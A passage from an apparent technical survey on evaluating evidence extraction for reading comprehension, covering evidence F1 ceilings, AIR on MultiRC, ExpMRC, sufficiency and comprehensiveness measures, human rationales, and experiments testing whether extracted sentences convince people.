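An extractor that always returns the same number of sentences cannot reach an evidence F1 of 1 on every question. If it returns k sentences and the annotators marked m, with k at least as large as m, then precision is at most m/k. Recall is at most 1, so

highest possible F1 = 2m / (k + m)

If k is smaller than m, precision can reach 1 but recall is at most k/m, which gives the same formula with k in place of m in the numerator.

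| Sentences returned | Highest F1 with 2 annotated | Highest F1 with 3 annotated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

Wang and colleagues give an average of 2.3 annotated sentences per MultiRC question. An extractor that returns five sentences can therefore reach a precision of at most 0.46 (2.3/5) and an F1 of at most 0.63 (4.6/7.3). Even if it found every annotated sentence, it would score below the agreement between people.

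Their extractor's evidence F1 scores, 60.8 with silver evidence and 63.1 with human labels, seem high given this ceiling. If both were computed on five sentences per question, 60.8 would require a recall of about 96%, and 63.1 would be just above the ceiling. With the slightly higher average of 2.37 from Khashabi and colleagues, the ceiling is 64.3, and 63.1 would still require a recall of about 98%.

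Such high recall is implausible for an extractor of that time. Neither the paper nor Wang's thesis gives the number of sentences used in this comparison. Both mention five sentences, but only for the tests with a reader. Wang and colleagues probably scored fewer than five against the annotations. If so, the evidence F1 of 60.8 and the reader's macro F1 of 70.5 were measured on different sets of sentences chosen by the same extractor.

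### A retriever that decides when to stop

Yadav, Bethard and Surdeanu (2020), in *Unsupervised Alignment-based Iterative Evidence Retrieval for Multi-hop Question Answering*, avoided a fixed number of sentences. Their method, AIR, needs no evidence labels. It starts with a query made of the question and one answer option, and scores each sentence S against the query Q:

score(Q, S) = Σ idf(q) × max cos(q, w)

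For each query word q, AIR finds the most similar word w in the sentence, using the cosine similarity between word vectors. It sums these similarities, giving rarer words more weight through idf. It takes the sentence with the highest sum, removes the query words that this sentence covers, and searches again with the rest. If very few query words remain, it adds words from the sentence it just found. The search ends when a new sentence covers no more query words or when none are left to cover.

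In the cake example, the query for the option "Tom" contains "dog", "ate", "cake" and "Tom". Suppose AIR first selects sentence 4, which covers "ate" and "cake". It then uses the remaining words to select sentence 2 and stops with exactly the annotated evidence.

Yadav and colleagues passed the sentences to RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and measured evidence F1 and answer quality on the MultiRC development set. For comparison, they selected a fixed number of sentences with the same scoring formula but without repeated searches.

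| What the reader received | Precision | Recall | Evidence F1 | Answer macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole paragraph | 17.4 | 100.0 | 29.6 | 73.9 |
| Best 2 sentences, single search | 62.4 | 55.6 | 58.8 | 72.6 |
| Best 5 sentences, single search | 35.2 | 77.1 | 48.4 | 73.7 |
| AIR, one chain of sentences | 66.2 | 63.1 | 64.2 | 74.7 |
| AIR, five chains combined | 28.6 | 84.1 | 44.9 | 77.2 |
| Annotated evidence | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.4 |

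Extracting five sentences instead of two lowers evidence F1 by 10.4 points because the extra sentences reduce precision, but it raises the answer score by 1.1.

Yadav and colleagues ran AIR five times from different first sentences and combined the five resulting chains. The precision and recall imply that this selection contains about seven sentences per question, or half a paragraph. Its evidence F1 is much lower than a single chain's, but the neural reader answers better from it than from any other extracted selection. Someone who chose an extractor by evidence F1 would therefore pick the single chain, even though the five combined chains are more useful to the machine. A person might prefer the single chain simply because there is less to read.

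The reader did best with the annotated evidence (last row), as GPT did in the earlier tests, so these results don't support a stronger conclusion. Evidence F1 is a poor predictor of how much selected sentences help a machine reader mainly when the selections differ in length.

AIR had the highest evidence F1 in the comparison, at 64.2. A RoBERTa extractor trained on human labels scored 62.3, and it scored the same with only 2% of the training data, so more labels of the same kind probably would not have helped much. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the annotation itself, since a second person's agreement with it is only about 0.75.

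### Other sentences that would do as well

Evidence F1 is computed as if the annotated set were the only correct one. Yadav and colleagues give a counterexample from QASC, a collection of science questions whose evidence comes from a store of about 17 million facts. The question is what exposure to oxygen and water can cause iron to do, and the correct option is "turn orange on the surface". The two annotated facts are that iron rusts in the presence of oxygen and water, and that rusting metal becomes orange on the surface.

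One of AIR's chains contains two facts: dissolved oxygen in water usually causes iron to oxidise, and iron turns orange when it combines with oxygen. Yadav and colleagues call the chains in this example imperfect but relevant, and many people would probably accept this one as support for the answer. But the chain shares no sentence with the annotation, so its precision and recall are both zero.

In QASC, the reader may often answer correctly using facts that no annotator listed. With AIR's five chains, it answered about 81% of the test questions correctly. On the development set, both annotated facts were among the ten best sentences for only 44.8% of questions. Some of the correct answers must be guesses or come from what the reader learned in training, but others probably use unlisted facts.

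MultiRC paragraphs are short, so they offer fewer alternatives, but the problem still arises when a question has several correct options. In the Mary question, an extractor that returned only sentences 10, 13 and 15 would have a recall of 3/5, even though those sentences are enough to support "Timothy".

The annotations are even less suited to false options. Khashabi and colleagues collected the evidence lists before three other workers wrote correct and incorrect options for each question. The finished questions have 5.4 options on average, 2.6 of them correct. The worker who listed the evidence had one correct answer in mind and could not have known which wrong answers a reader would later have to reject.

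DeYoung and colleagues nevertheless attached the same list of evidence sentences to every answer option, true or false. A model that rightly uses sentence 12 to label "Rick" false loses precision because that sentence is not on the list. They also describe the MultiRC lists as more or less comprehensive, meaning that annotators marked all the supporting evidence. But Khashabi and colleagues had asked for the sentences required to answer, and a question writer can list enough sentences to answer a question while leaving out others that also support the answer.

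### Questions about the whole text

Some questions have no small set of evidence sentences. Wang and colleagues found many of these when they annotated 500 RACE-Middle questions, including questions about the best title for a passage, where it was probably published, and what the writer would discuss next. At least one annotator left the evidence blank for 10.8% of the questions.

The two annotators agreed well overall, with a kappa of 0.87. This is higher than the 0.728 on MultiRC, perhaps because both annotators worked in one team and followed shared rules. Under one rule, for questions such as "Which statement is not true?", they marked either the sentences that implied the correct option or those that supported the other options, whichever set was smaller. A rule like this improves agreement, but an extractor that takes the other approach loses points for equally valid evidence.

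The questions with evidence had 2.1 annotated sentences on average and 8 at most. Wang and colleagues expect a higher average for RACE as a whole, because the high school questions are harder and the 2.1 figure excludes questions about the entire passage. In their released annotations, questions without suitable evidence have an empty list. Recall for these questions is zero divided by zero, so evidence F1 needs a special rule for them or has to leave them out.

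The extractor returns three sentences for every RACE question, even one about the best title. During training, one of the hand-written indicators favoured the first or last three sentences of the passage for questions of this kind, which is a sensible guess about where writers state their main point. But a user who sees three opening sentences beside a proposed title cannot tell that human annotators might have found no adequate evidence.

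### ExpMRC and the gap on exam questions

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *ExpMRC*, introduced a benchmark in English and Chinese that requires both an answer and its evidence. They skipped questions that concern the whole passage, need outside knowledge, or have evidence that merely repeats the question and answer. The scores therefore apply to questions for which a person could find a definite and reasonably interesting piece of evidence.

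The annotators marked the shortest stretch of text that could support the answer, even if it was not a full sentence. Each question has at least two reference stretches, chosen without seeing earlier annotators' choices, so a system is less likely to be penalised for differing from one person. The annotators also had to verify that the question and evidence alone were enough to pick out the correct answer, though people who already know the answer may be too quick to find the evidence sufficient. MultiRC's construction has no comparable step.

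Cui and colleagues scored evidence with word-level F1. The table compares their results on two parts of the benchmark: SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a Wikipedia passage, and RACE⁺, a new set of English exam questions similar to RACE.

| Evidence | SQuAD | RACE⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence most similar to the question and the model's answer | 81.9 | 48.0 |
| Sentence chosen with the correct answer | 88.2 | 49.9 |
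| Full sentence around the annotated evidence | 91.6 | 86.9 |
| People | 92.1 | 92.4 |

On SQuAD, finding the answer is almost enough to locate the evidence. On RACE⁺, a rule given the correct answer scores only 1.9 points higher than one that relies on the model's answer, because the correct option often shares few words with the sentence that supports it. Returning full sentences is a much smaller limitation, since an extractor that always found the right sentence would score 86.9, only 5.5 points below people.

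The human scores compare one annotator's choice with another's. Cui and colleagues treat these scores as a rough upper limit because the annotators had seen the correct answers or extra hints. A person who had to find both the answer and the evidence could score much lower.

Later systems narrowed the gap on RACE⁺ but did not close it. The best entry on the ExpMRC leaderboard, from July 2023, has an evidence F1 of 58.8 on the test set, compared with 90.5 for people. It answered 75.9% of the questions correctly. These results, like AIR's, come from models far weaker than the language models of 2026, so they are more useful for understanding the measure than for judging what a current model can do.

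Evidence F1 also ignores whether the system answered correctly. Cui and colleagues therefore report an overall score too, multiplying each question's answer score by its evidence score and averaging the results. If a question has one correct option, a wrong answer scores zero overall, however good the evidence is. On the development set of C³, the benchmark's Chinese exam questions, one model had the best answer and evidence scores but not the best overall score. Cui and colleagues checked its predictions and found more cases of good evidence with wrong answers and of poor evidence with correct ones.

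## Scoring sentences by their effect on the model

Evidence F1 compares two lists of sentences. Computing it doesn't require running the reader, so it cannot show whether the extracted sentences affected the reader's answer. Evaluators can test this with sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which measure how the reader's confidence changes when part of the text is deleted.

### Two subtractions

DeYoung and colleagues define both measures as differences between two probabilities:

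comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Here x is the full input, r is the evidence, and x \ r is the input without the evidence. The model predicts answer j from the full input, and m(·)ⱼ is the probability it gives to that answer.

In the cake example, Nina bakes a cake (sentence 1), Tom owns a dog called Biscuit (2), it rains (3), and Biscuit eats the cake (4). Suppose a reader with the full text gives "Tom" a probability of 0.90. This probability and those below are invented.

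| Evidence | Probability from the evidence alone | Probability without the evidence | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences 2 and 4 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Sentences 1 and 4 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

Sentences 2 and 4 are better on both measures. Their comprehensiveness is higher because the reader loses most of its confidence without them, and their sufficiency is lower because its confidence hardly drops when it reads them alone. The sufficiency score is easy to misread, since a low score means that the evidence is sufficient.

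Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, reverse the sign so that high scores are good on both measures:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ)

On this scale, sentences 2 and 4 score 0.95 and sentences 1 and 4 score 0.45. The reversed formula also ignores any gain in confidence. If the reader assigned "Tom" a probability of 0.97 from the evidence alone, the original formula would give −0.07 and the reversed one would give 1. Papers still use both versions, so a sufficiency of 0.05 can be very good in one paper and very poor in another.

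### When the two measures disagree

Some texts support the same answer twice. Suppose the cake story also says that Tom's dog is the only white one in the village (sentence 5) and that the baker saw a white dog running away with icing on its nose (sentence 6). Sentences 2 and 4 together point to Tom, and so do sentences 5 and 6. Suppose also that an idealised reader gives "Tom" 0.90 whenever it has at least one complete pair, and 0.20 otherwise.

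An extractor that returns sentences 2 and 4 gets a perfect sufficiency of 0 on DeYoung and colleagues' scale. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst result here, because the reader can still answer from sentences 5 and 6. An extractor that returns sentences 4 and 6, the two reports of the theft, breaks up both pairs, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.70. Sufficiency also rises to 0.70 because neither sentence names an owner, so the first extractor does better on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness.

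Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that evaluators have to justify their choice of measure by what the explanation claims and how people will use it, rather than treat the choice as a neutral technical decision. Their case study is the letter in which a US lender must give its principal reasons for refusing credit.

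If a system presents extracted sentences as enough to reach the answer, sufficiency is the relevant test. If it presents them as everything the answer depended on, they also need high comprehensiveness. In the longer cake story, sentences 2, 4 and 6 pass both tests, because they contain one complete pair and removing them leaves the other pair incomplete. But they leave out sentence 5, so good scores on both measures do not guarantee complete evidence.

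### Attention and LIME on MultiRC

DeYoung and colleagues report the two measures only for their word-importance methods. They compared three of these on one model: attention weights, gradients and LIME. Attention weights are numbers inside the model that set how much each word contributes to the representation the model classifies. Gradients show how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in a word's representation. LIME repeatedly hides random parts of the text, records the model's predictions, and fits a simple model to them. The simple model's weights are the word scores.

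The table shows the results on MultiRC. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures agreement with the annotators. For the other two columns, DeYoung and colleagues treated the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn as the evidence and averaged the effects.

| Word scores from | AUPRC (high is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
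| Attention | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Gradients | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| Random numbers | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

Attention matches the annotations most closely, but deleting its top words lowers the model's confidence barely more than deleting random words does. LIME matches the annotations less closely, but deleting its top words lowers the model's confidence about six times as much. LIME's sufficiency score is negative, which means that, on average, the model was more confident with only LIME's top words than with the full input.

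The pattern is common but not universal. Attention has the highest AUPRC on five of the benchmark's seven datasets, and LIME has the highest comprehensiveness on six. LIME leads on both measures for FEVER, the fact-checking set, and for e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

LIME probably has an advantage in this comparison, since it finds important words by hiding text and measuring how the output changes, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) make this point in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* about Shapley value sampling, a related method that adds words to the input in random order and credits each word with the resulting change in the output.

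Brinner and Zarrieß tested several methods on a BERT model that classifies movie reviews. Shapley value sampling had the best comprehensiveness (0.728) and the best sufficiency (−0.015, where lower is better). Their own method, MaRC, which favours runs of neighbouring words, agreed most closely with the annotators. Its token F1 was 0.473, compared with 0.428 for Shapley value sampling, and its IOU F1 was 0.163, compared with 0.079.

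The split therefore reappears with newer methods. But MaRC also beat LIME on all of these measures, with a comprehensiveness of 0.518 against 0.496, so a method can agree more closely with people without getting worse at identifying what the model uses.

### Scores from different models

The MultiRC scores above are comparable because they all come from one model. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that comparisons between models can mislead. They use two toy models that add up four inputs, each equal to 1, with these weights:

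| Model | Weights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Each model's weights are a perfectly faithful explanation of it. For comprehensiveness, Edin and colleagues remove the inputs one at a time, starting with the most important, and average the total loss of output after each removal. In the first model, the losses are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. In the second, they are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. For sufficiency, they start with the least important input. The second model gets better scores only because it relies mainly on one input.

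Comprehensiveness also depends on how inputs combine. In two other toy models, Edin and colleagues group the inputs into two pairs. No order of removal can push comprehensiveness above 0.6 when either member of a pair is enough, but it can reach 0.925 when both are necessary. Evidence repeated in a text will therefore tend to score lower than evidence whose parts depend on each other, even if both explanations are correct.

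Real language models differ in the same way. On one dataset, the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score relative to the lowest and highest scores possible for that model and text. Rescaling changed the ranking of models in their experiments. They also found eleven studies at leading conferences and journals that had compared models without such a correction.

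### Do the sentences people choose serve the model?

Carton and colleagues tested whether the evidence people mark, called a human rationale, affects a model's predictions. They used rationales from six datasets: MultiRC, FEVER, e-SNLI, two collections of movie reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. They trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, and deleted either the rationale or everything else.

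Human rationales often scored poorly. On five of the six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model overall, than for logistic regression or a random forest. The simpler models did not necessarily use the evidence better, because a model whose confidence barely changes will get a good sufficiency score for almost any evidence. The simpler models' comprehensiveness scores were very low, meaning that deleting the human rationale hardly affected them, while RoBERTa's ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5.

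Carton and colleagues give four examples of how a score can go wrong. High scores are good in both columns.

| Text and human rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator marked the release date but not the album's name. | 0.005 | 0.224 | The evidence does not identify the album |
| A comment contains two insults. The annotator marked one. | 1.0 | 0.001 | The other insult is enough for the same prediction |
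| A man "sits" in one sentence and is "laying" down in the other. The annotator marked both words. | 0.002 | 0.999 | The model has not learned that the two words conflict |
| A comment is harmless, so the annotator marked nothing. | 0.971 | 0.0 | The model predicts "no attack" even from an empty text |

Carton and colleagues blame the annotator for the first two cases and the measure for the last two. The album case resembles "He stalks Mary many ways", since the sentence with the release date refers to the album only as "it". The third rationale would satisfy most people, but its sufficiency is almost the lowest possible because of a gap in the model's knowledge.

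The scores also varied during training. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but sufficiency and comprehensiveness kept fluctuating. On MultiRC, comprehensiveness did not peak at the same time as accuracy. The same evidence can therefore score differently on two equally accurate versions of one model.

### Comparing with an empty text

To correct for what a model predicts without any evidence, Carton and colleagues compare each score with the result for an empty input. With S and C for sufficiency and comprehensiveness on their scale,

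normalised sufficiency = (S(r) − S(∅)) / (1 − S(∅))

normalised comprehensiveness = C(r) / C(x)

S(∅) is the sufficiency with no evidence, and C(x) is the comprehensiveness of the whole text. Both results are limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the cake reader gives "Tom" 0.25 with no text, which makes S(∅) 0.35 and C(x) 0.65. For sentences 2 and 4, sufficiency changes from 0.95 to 0.92. For sentences 1 and 4, it falls from 0.45 to 0.15, because 0.35 of the original 0.45 was available without any evidence.

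On the Wikipedia comments, this correction sharply lowered the sufficiency of rationales for harmless comments, most of which contain few or no marked words. On FEVER, it removed most of the difference in comprehensiveness between supported and refuted claims. On MultiRC, human evidence remained more comprehensive for options labeled false than for those labeled true. Carton and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from how the task interacts with what the model learns.

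*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) uses the same normalisation to compare models and tasks more fairly. This normalisation corrects for the model's default prediction, but not for how many words a model relies on or how it combines them. Edin and colleagues' rescaling takes both into account.

### Removing the evidence bit by bit

A single score cannot show whether every part of the evidence is necessary. For example, the whole text is always sufficient for the model's own prediction. Carton and colleagues therefore moved random words from each human rationale into the rest of the text, 5% more at each step, and tracked how fast the two normalised scores fell.

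| If the evidence is mostly | Sufficiency falls | Comprehensiveness falls |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, with each word informative by itself | fast | fast |
| Redundant | slowly | fast |
| Irrelevant | slowly | slowly |
| Made of parts that depend on each other | fast | slowly |

On MultiRC, sufficiency fell fast and comprehensiveness fell slowly. Removing a few words from the evidence soon made it inadequate, but adding those words to the rest of the text did not let the model recover its answer from that text. Carton and colleagues conclude that the pieces of MultiRC evidence depend on each other, as one would expect from questions written to need several sentences. The movie reviews and Wikipedia comments showed the redundant pattern, as hostile comments and glowing reviews usually repeat themselves.

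Carton and colleagues removed words, not sentences, so some of this dependence must be between words in the same sentence. The finding still matters for extractors that score each sentence separately. They can easily miss the sentence that identifies "he" or "it", because that sentence is useful only together with another one.

### Accuracy on the evidence alone

Human evidence in MultiRC had an average sufficiency of 0.85 for RoBERTa, where higher scores are better. The model's accuracy rose when it received only the evidence, although the score might suggest that it lost something without the rest of the paragraph. But on e-SNLI, a sufficiency of 0.77 came with a clear fall in accuracy.

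The two results are compatible because sufficiency compares the model's prediction from the evidence with its own prediction from the full paragraph, not with the correct answer. Suppose the model wrongly labels an option false with a probability of 0.80 from the full paragraph, but gives "false" only 0.30 from the evidence alone. The evidence has corrected the mistake, yet sufficiency is 0.50, the drop in the probability of the original prediction. Counting this change against the evidence is appropriate when measuring faithfulness, but misleading for anyone who wants correct answers.

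Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) measured the gain in *What to Learn, and How*. They used BERT to label each MultiRC option true or false, and it was right for 68% of options when given the full paragraph and 74% when given only the human evidence. In one story, Susan calls all five of her friends to invite them to a birthday party. A model that selected its own words missed the number of friends and rejected the correct answer, "5". The same model accepted that answer when given the human evidence.

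The gain of six points is the net result of changes in both directions. BERT answered wrongly from 26% of the human rationales, and in 27% of those cases it would have been right with the full paragraph. Replacing the paragraph with the rationale therefore turned about 7% of all answers from right to wrong and corrected about 13%.

A model trained on whole texts has never seen a paragraph with most of its words missing. It may do badly on these tests for that reason alone, in which case they underestimate the evidence. Researchers can also train the model on shortened texts, but then it may learn to infer the answer from which words annotators marked. On e-SNLI, accuracy on human rationales rose to almost 100% after this training. Carton and colleagues think the rationales probably give away the label, because annotators followed different marking instructions for each label. They expect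 the true value of human evidence to lie between the results with and without the extra training.

### Why copying the annotators is not the best target

If giving BERT human evidence helps it, an extractor that learned to find the same evidence should help too. Carton and colleagues first tested how accurate such an extractor would have to be. They dropped words from the human evidence for MultiRC or added irrelevant ones. The evidence lost its advantage over the full paragraph once about 40% of its words were missing. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm.

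Ordinary training penalises the two errors equally. Carton and colleagues penalised missed words more heavily. They also made the extractor select whole sentences, and they gave the reader the full paragraph with the selected sentences tagged as important, so it could still see any sentence the extractor missed. The results on MultiRC were as follows.

| Model | Answer accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 against annotators |
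|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with the full paragraph | 68.1 | – | – | – |
| Word selector without human labels | 67.2 | 18.5 | 27.9 | 22.2 |
| Word selector trained to copy annotators | 67.0 | 41.5 | 52.9 | 46.5 |
| Best variant with all three changes | 71.2 | 44.9 | 78.4 | 57.1 |

Learning to copy the annotators' selections doubled the overlap with them, but the answers were slightly worse than with the full paragraph. The best variant scored 3.1 points higher than BERT with the full paragraph, and most of its improvement in overlap came from recall. More than half of the words it selected were still ones the annotators had not marked. Yadav and colleagues similarly found that the reader did better with five combined chains of sentences than with one cleaner chain.

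The gain is statistically significant, but it is probably somewhat inflated because Carton and colleagues chose this variant as the best of 72. The gains were smaller on FEVER (1.3 points) and e-SNLI (0.4 points), and the e-SNLI gain was not significant. Tagging also weakens the explanation, because a reader that still has the whole paragraph may not have used the tagged sentences.

The last idea they tried was to skip human rationales when the model could not answer correctly from them. This filter did not help on any dataset. On MultiRC, accuracy was 71.0% with it and 71.2% without it.

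### Can sufficiency identify useful rationales?

Two studies from 2025 examined whether sufficiency can predict which human rationales are worth training on. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) used six datasets, which covered tasks such as detecting arguments, hate speech and names but did not include MultiRC. They fine-tuned four small language models (110 to 160 million parameters), including BERT, three times on each task.

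Kamp and colleagues follow DeYoung and colleagues' sign convention, in which lower sufficiency scores are better. They expected that the more sufficient the rationales were, the more easily models would learn to recognise them and the more models would benefit from training that directs their attention to the marked words. Sufficiency did not correlate with how well a model learned to recognise rationale words. For BERT, better sufficiency went with a larger benefit from the attention training, but the correlation (−0.49) rests on six data points and is far from significant (p = 0.33). The attention training raised the average score on only six to eight of the 14 task versions, depending on the model.

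Among individual texts, contrary to Kamp and colleagues' expectation, BERT and GPT-Neo classified the tenth with the worst sufficiency scores much more accurately than the tenth with the best. For BERT, the difference was 62 percentage points on the task where attention training had helped most. Part of this gap probably comes from how the score is calculated. Kamp and colleagues illustrate it with the probability of the correct label, which can fall sharply only if it started high, and a high starting probability usually means that the model was right.

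They propose calling the measure "contextual impact", because a high value shows that the unmarked text affected the prediction but doesn't show that the marked words were uninformative. This name better describes the subtraction, which always involves both the evidence and the rest of the text.

Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested sufficiency as a filter on a much larger scale in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*. The task was to identify, from a pathology report, which of 69 possible sites a cancer began in. Cancer data specialists, not the treating doctors, had marked 99,125 short passages as reasons for a diagnosis. The passages average about 14 words, or 4% of a report.

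Metzner and colleagues added these passages to the training data as separate examples. They then tried keeping only passages with sufficiency scores above a threshold, where higher scores are better. As a control, they added additional full reports instead. The table gives the results for their basic model on 22,012 test reports. Macro F1 gives rare cancers the same weight as common ones.

| Training data | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
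|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 0.885 | 0.567 |
| The same, plus all 96,679 training passages | 0.888 | 0.571 |
| The same, plus 94,176 passages with sufficiency above 0.2 | 0.890 | 0.586 |
| The same, plus 80,950 passages with sufficiency above 0.817 | 0.888 | 0.580 |
| The same, plus 96,679 further reports | 0.903 | 0.611 |

The stricter filter did no better than the looser one, and with a second model it lowered macro F1 to 0.610, from 0.617 with all the passages. When Metzner and colleagues added only 100 to 1,000 passages for each of ten common cancers, filtering had no consistent effect. Adding more reports worked best for both models, and the researchers recommend spending annotation time on those if accuracy is the goal.

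They also trained the basic model on the marked passages alone and tested it on complete reports. Its accuracy was 0.801, compared with 0.885 after training on complete reports. Some of this loss must come from the change in length, since the model learned from a few words and then had to classify several hundred. When they instead cut the marked passages out of the training reports, accuracy was 0.881. The model could learn the task almost as well without the passages that specialists had marked as the reason for the diagnosis, probably because a report contains other clues to the site.

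The specialists marked passages only where they disagreed with an automatic system's top-ranked diagnosis. The sample may therefore contain unusually difficult reports, and passages from more typical reports might have been more useful for training.

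## Testing the sentences on people

To find out whether extracted sentences convince people, researchers have to show people the sentences and record their responses. Few have done this, and the tasks differ between experiments. In some, people answer a question from the sentences alone. In others, they judge whether a system's answer is right, or say which of two explanations they prefer.

### Choosing the sentence that best supports an answer

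Perez and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained a reader, which they call the judge, to answer multiple-choice questions, and assigned an extractor, or agent, to each answer option. An agent has to support its option whether or not that option is correct. It picks sentences one at a time by this rule:

e(i, t) = argmax over e′ of p(i | {S(e′)} ∪ E(i, t − 1), Q, A)

S(e′) is sentence number e′ of the text, Q is the question, and A is the list of options. E(i, t − 1) contains the sentences that the agent for option i has already picked, and p is the probability the judge assigns to option i. At each step t, the agent adds the sentence that raises this probability the most. The first step starts from an empty set, so the agent picks the sentence that gives option i the highest probability on its own.

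Suppose the question "Whose dog ate the cake?" has only two options, "Tom" and "Nina", and the judge reads one sentence at a time. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Sentence | "Tom" | "Nina" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nina baked a cake for the village fair. | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2. Her neighbour Tom owns a dog called Biscuit. | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 3. It rained all morning before the fair opened. | 0.50 | 0.50 |
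| 4. While Nina was looking for an umbrella, Biscuit ate the whole cake. | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The agent for "Tom" picks sentence 2, and the agent for "Nina" picks sentence 1. If each agent could add another sentence, the agent for "Tom" would try pairing sentence 2 with each of the other sentences.

A search agent applies the rule by running the judge on every sentence and comparing the results. A learned agent is a BERT model that reads the whole passage and predicts how each sentence would affect the judge, without running the judge at test time. Perez and colleagues trained three versions: one predicted the sentence that search would pick, another the judge's probability for the option, and the third the change in that probability. Training these agents requires the judge's outputs but no answer key, although the judge itself was trained on correct answers.

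### How often people picked the supported answer

Perez and colleagues used 100 test questions from RACE and 100 from DREAM. The teachers who wrote these exams had deliberately made the wrong options plausible. Workers on Mechanical Turk read a question, its options and a single sentence, and picked an answer without seeing the rest of the passage. For each agent, five workers answered every combination of question and supported option, which gives 2,000 answers on RACE. A bonus for above-average accuracy gave workers a reason to look for the correct answer and not just the one the sentence seemed to favour. For comparison, three annotators chose the best supporting sentence for each option.

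The table shows how often workers picked the supported option, in per cent.

| Who or what chose the sentence | RACE, all options | RACE, right option | RACE, wrong option | DREAM, right option | DREAM, wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 25.0 | 52.5 | 15.8 | 43.3 | 28.4 |
| People | 41.6 | 75.1 | 30.4 | 84.9 | 33.5 |
| Search with a word-similarity judge (fastText) | 37.1 | 74.2 | 24.7 | 75.6 | 24.5 |
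| Search with BERT-base as judge | 38.4 | 68.4 | 28.4 | 82.5 | 34.6 |
| Search with BERT-large as judge | 40.1 | 71.0 | 29.9 | 79.4 | 38.7 |
| Learned agent predicting BERT-base's probability | 42.0 | 74.6 | 31.1 | 77.3 | 36.3 |

When workers see no sentence, the overall figure on RACE must be 25%, because a worker picks one of four options and each option is the supported one once.

The learned agent's sentences convinced workers about as often as the sentences people chose. The difference of 0.4 points is negligible, because each figure would have a standard error of about 1.1 points even if all 2,000 answers were independent, and answers to the same question are not. An appendix to the paper gives 38.1% instead of 41.6% for the sentences people chose, but this is probably an error, because it is lower than the appendix's figures for both middle school questions (46.4%) and high school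 questions (39.5%).

The learned agent's lead of 3.6 points over search with the same judge is larger, though still uncertain. Perez and colleagues suspect that search sometimes found sentences that swayed the judge but people would not accept as evidence. On DREAM, search was slightly ahead, at 50.5% to 50.0% over all options.

Workers who saw no sentence already picked the correct RACE answer 52.5% of the time, so right and wrong options need separate comparisons. Seeing the learned agent's sentence for the correct answer raised their accuracy to 74.6%. When the agent supported a wrong option, its sentence raised the share of workers who picked that option from 15.8% to 31.1%, but most still chose another. Sentences that people selected to support a wrong option did no better, at 30.4%, probably because many passages contain no sentence that makes the wrong option believable.

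This experiment is the strongest evidence that sentences chosen for their effect on a model can also convince people. Workers also tended to pick the supported option more often when the judge had given it a higher probability from the same sentence. Useful sentences therefore usually convince people on these exam questions, though some do not, as Wang and colleagues warned.

The test was narrow, however. Each worker saw only one sentence, whereas the questions in Khashabi and colleagues' MultiRC can't be answered from any single sentence. On RACE questions that require reasoning over several sentences, workers still picked the learned agent's option 41.9% of the time, but those questions had not been filtered as strictly as MultiRC's. Each agent also selected sentences to support a given option, while Wang and colleagues' extractor takes all the options as input and selects relevant sentences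 without favoring any option.

Workers had to pick an option even if the sentence was little help, so some picks must be guesses. Perez and colleagues did not ask how confident the workers were. They also did not compare the picks with annotated evidence, so the experiment relates how convincing people find a sentence to its effect on a model, but not to evidence F1.

### Three sentences in place of eighteen

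In a second test, Perez and colleagues let the agents compete. Each agent contributed one sentence for its own option, and workers read the sentences together in passage order. On average, workers read 3.3 sentences per RACE question instead of the 18.2 in the full passage, and 2.4 instead of 12.2 on DREAM.

A sentence that persuades people on its own can become less persuasive next to a better one. One RACE question asks what causes many big fires, and the options are cigarettes, the fires themselves, dry grass and people's carelessness. Workers who read only one agent's sentence picked that agent's option, whichever it was. Workers who read all four agents' sentences picked carelessness, the correct answer, without seeing the rest of the passage.

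The table gives the workers' accuracy in per cent.

| What workers read | RACE | DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 82.3 | 93.0 |
| Sentences chosen by people | 73.5 | 82.3 |
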